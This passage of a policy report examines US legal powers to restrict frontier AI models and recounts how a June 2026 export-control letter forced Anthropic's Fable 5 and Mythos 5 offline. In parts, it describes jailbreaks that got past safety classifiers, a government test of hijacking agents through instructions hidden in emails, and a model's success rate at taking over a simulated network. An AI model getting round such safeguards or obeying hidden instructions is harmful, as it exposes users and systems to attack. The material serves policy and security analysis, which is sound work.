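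Declaring an emergency is rarely much of an obstacle. According to a count cited by the Institute for Law & AI, presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and IEEPA was the sole or main statute for 65 of them. Biden's AI order relied on an existing emergency for its rules on foreign cloud customers, one that Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over hackers based abroad.

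IEEPA could support strong measures when a foreign party is involved. The government could require an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas, or a foreign developer to meet security conditions before selling in the United States. It could also prohibit the transactions. In early 2026, however, the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs that Trump had based on IEEPA, which made ambitious uses of the act riskier.

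IEEPA also has an exemption that could matter for AI. The president may not use the act to regulate personal communications, or "information" and "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Language models produce mostly text, so a developer could argue that selling access to one means selling information. That argument is harder to make for the weights, because people don't read them. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether the exemption covers weights sent overseas.

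IEEPA probably would not cover the US-only sale, so that question would not come up. An American company is selling to American customers, and no foreigner has an interest in the sale. The president could declare an emergency over foreign hackers who might steal or misuse the model, but that threat would not give a foreigner such an interest. The government would have a stronger case if one customer were the New York branch of a German bank. It could then block that transaction and leave the others alone.

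### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of items with both civilian and military uses. It can be used without a declared emergency and does not expire. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of more than 3,000 kinds of goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can refuse the licence, so a licence requirement can amount to a ban.

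Export law also applies inside the United States when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person. The regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An American company may therefore need a licence to show controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose.

BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending one company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately. In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia from sending certain AI chips to China and Russia without a licence, because it saw a risk of military use.

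The power to send these letters depends on how somemight use the export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) ties the power to work on weapons of mass destruction, and the Institute for Law & AI adds support for the military intelligence services of certain countries. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking does not fit neatly into these categories. Even so, Just Security considers ECRA the most likely basis for the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. The directive was the government's first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

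ECRA's reach also depends on what counts as exporting a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates the weights from the model's answers and from access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to control because they are plainly technology. But online customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect only the developer's foreign employees and transfers abroad.

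A model's answers are harder to classify. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, which could include a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon. That reading would justify making the developer block such answers. Rozenshtein argues that the government would have to show that the developer's filters do not work to justify cutting off every foreign user.

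Export controls are least certain to cover access to a model, because they have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law was insufficient.

If only citizens and permanent residents used the model in the example, there would be no export and BIS could not require a licence. But sales to US customers usually give some foreign persons access too, since American banks and software companies employ people on visas. If BIS could lawfully require a licence for access by any foreign person, the company would have to check every user's nationality or close the service. A supplier with fifty business customers could probably write such checks into its contracts,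 but a consumer service with millions of accounts might have to shut down until it built a system to do them.

ECRA could therefore delay the sale, or halt it for a while, but the company could resume once it had excluded the foreign users.

### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried a more systematic control on AI models in the last days of the Biden administration, when it published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule dealt with exports of AI chips, but it also put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list. The model control covered those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order.

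The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists several exclusions from the rule. The rule did not control open weights. It also did not control any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model's training had passed the threshold. Better open models would therefore have exempted more closed ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights to most of the world without applying for a licence, though BIS imposed security conditions on storing the most advanced US weights abroad.

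The rule would not have affected the company in the example, which keeps its weights in the United States. It was meant to stop weights from reaching hostile countries and did not restrict domestic sales of access to a running model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, as Thompson Hine reported in *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS sent the planned formal repeal to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The rule therefore seems to have remained unrepealed for at least ten months after the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies could still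 face some legal risk, because the government can take enforcement action over ECRA violations for five years.

### Why open weights largely escape export law

The diffusion rule's exclusion of open weights matches a general limit in the Export Administration Regulations, which usually do not apply to software or data that is "published", meaning available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. Open weights therefore generally need no export license, even though anyone abroad can download them.

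BIS writes these regulations and could try to narrow the exclusion, for example by requiring a licence before a developer first uploads the weights of a dangerous model. Such a rule would face a challenge under the First Amendment, because courts in the 1990s struck down similar controls on publishing encryption software. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government might have a better chance of defending a rule on weights, because they instruct a computer and convey nothing to a reader.

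The regulations also forbid Americans to support foreign nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes, and "support" includes any service that a person knows may help. Giving a known weapons programme access to a model could count as support, even if the model were open. But the rule depends on the developer knowing of a prohibited use, so it would be a weak basis for stopping a general release.

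ECRA thus works poorly at both extremes. A company that sells only to Americans exports little or nothing, and a company that publishes its weights worldwide can rely on the exclusion for published technology.

### Foreign suppliers and federal contracts

In May 2019, Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, which was meant to protect American networks from foreign suppliers. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit deals in information and communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, if the deals pose an unacceptable risk. In 2024 the department used this power to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It could try to do the same to a Chinese company that offered a dangerous model to American customers, but the power does not cover an American company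 selling a model it built itself.

The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president set policy for government purchasing, and courts have generally upheld contract conditions with a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency. An order could direct agencies to buy only from developers that submit their models for testing. The Institute for Law & AI also considers a contract clause that would forbid contractors to publish any sufficiently advanced model before a safety review. It expects courts to accept safety conditions in AI contracts, although several appeals courts blocked Biden's attempt to use the same act to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated.

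If the company in the example had large federal contracts, such a clause could also stop its sale to private customers. But the company could give up the contracts and go ahead. The institute suggests closing this gap by forbidding contractors to do business with developers that reject the conditions, which would put pressure on companies that sell nothing to the government. Such a rule would be new, and the less a condition has to do with what the government itself buys, the harder it is to defend as a matter of efficient purchasing.

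### Secrecy laws

The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing "Restricted Data", which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, even when a private person produces it. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the Energy Department might use the Act to license AI models. The department would issue a regulation treating models that fail certain safety tests as likely to produce Restricted Data, and would then require a permit for them.

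That approach might work against a model that can design a warhead, and it would cover a sale between Americans. It would not cover the model in the example, which is dangerous because of its hacking skills. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act mainly as a precedent for a future law on classifying AI research, and argues that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models.

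The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone seeks a patent. If a defence agency concludes that publishing the invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the applicant to keep it secret and must withhold the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Such an order could prevent the publication of a new training method. A developer can avoid this by relying on trade secrecy instead of applying for a patent. The company in the example does not need a patent to sell access to its model.

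### Other laws that reach domestic sales

The Federal Trade Commission Act covers sales between Americans and can be used without an emergency. It prohibits unfair business practices, defined as those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The commission could argue that selling a powerful hacking tool with weak safeguards meets this test, since the victims of an attack may never have dealt with the seller.

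The commission has used the same prohibition in lawsuits over poor data security. Most ended in settlements that required companies to adopt better practices and accept outside audits. A few settlements also required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. A similar case against an AI developer might end with a court order or a settlement that restricted the model. But the commission would have to prove its case against each company, and the Institute for Law & AI cites commentators who call the act an "awkward tool" for threats to national security.

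Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is far more drastic. In a war or declared national emergency, it lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress was thinking of radio transmitters, but the wording might cover many modern computers and data centres. If it does, the president could try to shut down the servers that run the model. No president has ever used the section, and the institute doubts that courts would let a president stretch it that far.

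The laws against biological and chemical weapons also allow the government to seek a court order before any harm occurs. They apply to people who knowingly help develop such weapons, so they would not cover the cyber model in the example. No court has applied them to a general-purpose tool that someone else might misuse.

A president facing the US-only sale could get information quite easily and might get an early look at the model. To stop the sale, he would have to stretch one of these laws well beyond its past uses or rely on the company's federal contracts. The table compares the powers.

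| Law | What must come first | Whom it reaches | Strongest measure it could support | The US-only sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPA, Title I | A link to national defence; the act must be in force | Companies in the United States | Priority access, perhaps a compelled contract for testing; a ban only on an untested reading | Early access, probably no ban |
| DPA, section 705 | A defined purpose and no adequate data elsewhere | Anyone with relevant information | Reports and inspections | Reporting only |
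| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Transactions with a foreign interest | Ban, unless the informational exemption applies | No, unless a foreign party is involved |
| ECRA | A listed item, or notice of a prohibited use or user | Exports, including releases to foreign persons in the United States | Licence requirement and refusal; published technology generally exempt | Only foreign users, but could force a temporary shutdown |
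| Executive Order 13873 | A supplier tied to a foreign adversary and an unacceptable risk | Deals in foreign technology | Ban | No |
| Procurement Act | A close connection to efficient purchasing | Companies that want federal contracts | Testing or approval as a contract condition | Only if the company wants the contracts |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons | Anyone who might disclose it | Court order against disclosure, perhaps a permit | No |
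| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application and a finding of harm | The applicant | Secrecy order | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Evidence of unfair or deceptive conduct | Most businesses | Court order or settlement restricting the model | Possibly, after a lawsuit |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | War or a declared national emergency | Certain electronic devices | Closure or seizure of servers | Only on an untested reading |

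## What happened when the government forced a model offline in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used export-control law to require the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

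### Two versions of one model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest protections against misuse that Anthropic had yet applied. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one of the model's main safeguards, a set of smaller AI systems called classifiers that check each conversation and block the model's answer when a request looks like part of a cyberattack. Classifiers make mistakes, and some users word their requests to get past them (jailbreaking). Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to also block a wide band of requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would only get answers to requests in that band. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range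 of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June.

The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told officials about the launch date several times and they did not object. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the company also says it had explicit approval. In the same article, an administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that a jailbreak was possible, because it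 doubts that any developer can yet make a model fully resistant.

### An earlier quarrel over Mythos

Officials were already uneasy about who was using Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about fifty more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The company most often named in the press denied any such ties, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off the customer quickly when the government asked.

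The White House first threatened export controls over that customer a couple of weeks before it acted. The National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Post. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* traced the decision partly to fears about China. So the jailbreak report that arrived on 11 June probably hastened a step that some officials already wanted.

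### From a phone call to a shutdown

The report came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers had found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

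Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to the company's side, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without saying what it was. Anthropic kept them running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The officials had asked for more than the letter required. They wanted the models taken offline for everyone, but no statute clearly let them order that, so Lutnick used a law that restricts exports.

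The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Rozenshtein summarises Sacks as saying that the government turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and claimed that staff had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company never refused to fix anything.

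Both sides could be giving honest accounts. If officials demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes without giving details, and the company answered by arguing that the problem was minor, its answer would have sounded to them like a refusal.

### How serious was the weakness?

Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

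Anthropic later published tests to support this. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need from any AI model. Anthropic had given her the report, but others in her field agreed with her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company that weekend, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic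 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this jailbreak, because the government has released no technical findings to counter the company's tests. But officials could also have worried about future jailbreaks. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. A minor bypass two days after launch gave some reason to question how long the other safeguards would hold.

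### The legal basis for the letter

Lawyers at first had to guess which law Lutnick had used, because neither side published the letter. Just Security and Rozenshtein correctly inferred that it was an is-informed letter under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), mainly because it came from the Commerce Department and took effect immediately. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June, and Bloomberg published the text the next day, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

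In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, quoting Bloomberg). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this section before. The other is a regulation that lets the department demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk but did not give the facts behind it.

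The letter's breadth surprised lawyers more than its form. Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters about chips, normally concerning particular customers who might pass the goods to a weapons programme. Lutnick relied on a rule about the intelligence services of a few hostile countries to restrict access for every foreign person. Anthropic needed a licence to give access to a Canadian lawyer in Toronto, or to a British engineer on a work visa in its own offices. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

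Past statements by BIS add to the doubt about whether online access to a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not amount to receiving it.

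The letter did not explain why access counted as an export, so Commerce's response can only be inferred. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the department would point to distillation, in which a developer copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. The essay rejects this argument because export rules don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to its source code. If that possibility does not make the program controlled technology, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers controlled technology either.

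Opinions of the letter's legality became more critical as more of it became public. Before the text was released, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Three days later, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, on Monday. The press reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

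Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. As a side effect, Fable 5 now rejects more harmless requests from people writing or debugging software.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluator, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not seem to have published the results, so this claim relies on the company's account. If it is accurate, the government's testers thought well even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. The new classifier would then have been a modest improvement, and Anthropic's promises about future conduct may have mattered as much.

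Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) counts about 100 American organisations on the list. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. Bringing back the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if officials cared most about who had access, since they could check about a hundred known customers but not millions of strangers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

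He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the terms need careful scrutiny even though the crisis has passed. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). He did not say what a model had to do to meet that description.

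Anthropic published a more specific list of commitments. When a model significantly advances capabilities that matter for national security, the company will give designated officials early access to it and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them test both. It will also quickly report significant jailbreaks, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It is unclear which of these commitments Lutnick had insisted on. Anthropic says it was already doing some of this work.

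The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Neither side had such a scale in June. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work.

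### Was Anthropic singled out?

The letter went only to Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration in court. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after the dispute over military uses of Claude. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that speculation when he welcomed the export controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon.

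The government responded that Mythos was more dangerous than its rivals. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also denied that a complaint from a rival or investor had decided the matter. He told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He referred questions about that evaluation to CAISI.

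The government's distinction is coherent, because it concerns what the model could do with its safeguards removed, whereas Anthropic's tests addressed what Amazon's researchers had obtained from it. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a comparable model two weeks later, which suggests it would have tried to restrain any company with such a model.

Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration seem to have made the response harsher. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix", and others complained about the politics of a security expert the company had enlisted. By these accounts, the company's manner with officials affected what happened to its product, though a developer's manner is little evidence of whether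 its model is dangerous.

### Control without an executive order

Lutnick forced Fable 5 offline by letter, using powers that Congress had given his department, and President Trump signed nothing to order it. Ten days earlier, Trump had issued an executive order that disclaimed any new licensing requirement for AI models. The letter did not violate that disclaimer, which left existing statutes alone, but it made the disclaimer less reassuring. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accused the administration of bypassing its own order to use "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

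Officials nevertheless said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, and several sources told Fox Business that the government had described Fable 5 as its first test case. The order is voluntary and its framework was not yet due, so it is unclear what Anthropic could have breached.

The government could issue the letter quickly because few people had to agree to it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the committee that they don't have to formally sign off on is-informed letters, and that they hadn't signed off on this one. Anthropic got no hearing, and its customers weren't warned.

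Commerce also did not publish a standard that other developers could follow. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the controls. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that ECRA sets out for controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown suggests a more open approach, in which BIS would add a temporary entry to its public control list with technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

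The letter did not apply to Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic did not already require proof of nationality. If it had, they would have kept a model that officials considered a national security threat, even though an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

A company could therefore prepare for such a letter by building nationality checks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and customers to consider whether they need such checks. If many companies built them, the next letter of this kind would shut out foreigners and leave the domestic service running.

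In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but repeated that it should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The company warned that applying the June standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

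### Customers and allies

Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to stop partway through a job. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most had no claim under their contracts, because the supplier was obeying the law. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a court to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). According to TechSpot, the company said that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive.

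Some of the organisations that lost Mythos 5 had been using it to find flaws in their own systems. Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Approved American organisations got the model back on 26 June, but foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to keep waiting. The measure, meant to prevent attacks, also delayed defensive work, though nobody has shown that an attack succeeded as a result.

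Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a similar reaction to AI, even from friendly countries. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees with the more alarmed European readings and argues that the controls may have been a justified response to a security problem or a clumsy one, but that nobody should see them as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at allies.

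The shutdown also conflicted with the administration's trade policy, which promotes exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government" (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, claims that European and Asian customers are now looking at Chinese open-weight models, which no government can shut down remotely. How many have adopted them is unclear.

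### The next launch

OpenAI was the first developer affected. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the administration's request. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved each customer's access. It calls this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

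That arrangement went beyond Trump's June order, which gives officials no veto over a developer's early partners. It was formally a request that OpenAI could have declined, but two weeks earlier OpenAI had watched a competitor lose its best products in a single evening. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. It accepted the limits as the quickest way to a wider release, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July, as DW reported.

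Anthropic's relations with Washington recovered over the summer. In early September, Lutnick said the company was "back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)), after one of its executives spoke with him and Cairncross several times.

Developers still faced the threat of another letter. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward if sharing was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the president's order.

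## Who would decide which models are too dangerous, and by what test?

Howard Lutnick had no published test for identifying dangerous models when he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

An executive order that restricts dangerous models has to say which models it covers. Biden's order used a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used in training. Trump's June order uses a capability threshold, based on what a model can do in tests. An order also has to say who decides. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but no test can determine whether that is too often, because the answer depends on how much risk the public should accept and how much the model helps defenders.

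### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make its prediction for each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

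A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. This is a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, so its developer would not have had to report it. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 20% above the threshold. Its developer could have avoided reporting by stopping at 16 trillion tokens, or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the model would probably have been almost as good.

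The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can work out in advance whether a rule covers it, and an inspector can check the answer against the company's chips and running time. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes defining a frontier developer by a threshold of 10^26 operations for now, because only a handful of models on the market exceed it. The government would later replace the threshold with a capability test. Officials could also designate companies case by case if those companies had plainly arranged their work to stay below the threshold.

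### What a compute threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years, so the model above, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would match one trained with 2.9 × 10^26 operations using methods two years older. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models unless someone keeps lowering it.

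Further training can also change a model greatly with little extra compute. DeepSeek took the base version of V3 and rewarded it for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 had cost about $294,000, a small fraction of the cost of V3. Tools increase a model's capabilities further, and using them does not count as training. A model that can run code, read the error message and try again can break into systems that it could not have attacked in a single answer.

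Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that compute is the wrong measure of which models are dangerous. Models with military uses can need far fewer than 10^26 operations. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about fourteen times less powerful than a leading AI chip. Researchers have also used a Chinese-origin dataset to train a system that identifies radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

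These examples are good evidence against treating compute as a measure of military danger in general. They matter less for orders about frontier models, because those orders cover general-purpose systems that could help a stranger attack a bank. So far, the models that alarmed officials in Washington have been among the largest and most expensive, and a compute threshold would probably have covered them.

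When the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it cited the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy, but did not discuss whether the models had become less dangerous. Gupta and Reddie think the rule was easy to drop this way because nobody had defined the harm that the threshold was supposed to prevent. They propose "live" benchmarks, which testers keep updating, to measure whether a system can do specific harmful things. A president could also abandon a threshold based on these benchmarks, but would find it harder to avoid discussing the danger.

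Compute makes more sense for choosing which models to test than for deciding which to block. A large model may be harmless, and the company that built it should be able to show that.

### What capability tests miss

A test shows what the testers got a model to do, and someone else may get it to do more. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, tested how easily attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it read, such as an email. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, while attacks the testers designed for the model they were testing worked 81% of the time. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

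The same problem affects tests of hacking skill. Mythos Preview took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network in three of ten attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail 34% of the time. Each attempt takes time and computing power, and the government has 30 days under the June order.

Small tests also give imprecise scores. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can solve half of all problems of a certain kind, and it solves twelve out of twenty in the test. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so it may still fall below the threshold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose writers include former AI chiefs from the NSA and NIST, says evaluators too often leave this uncertainty out of their results. It concludes that there is "no settled science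 of frontier assessment".

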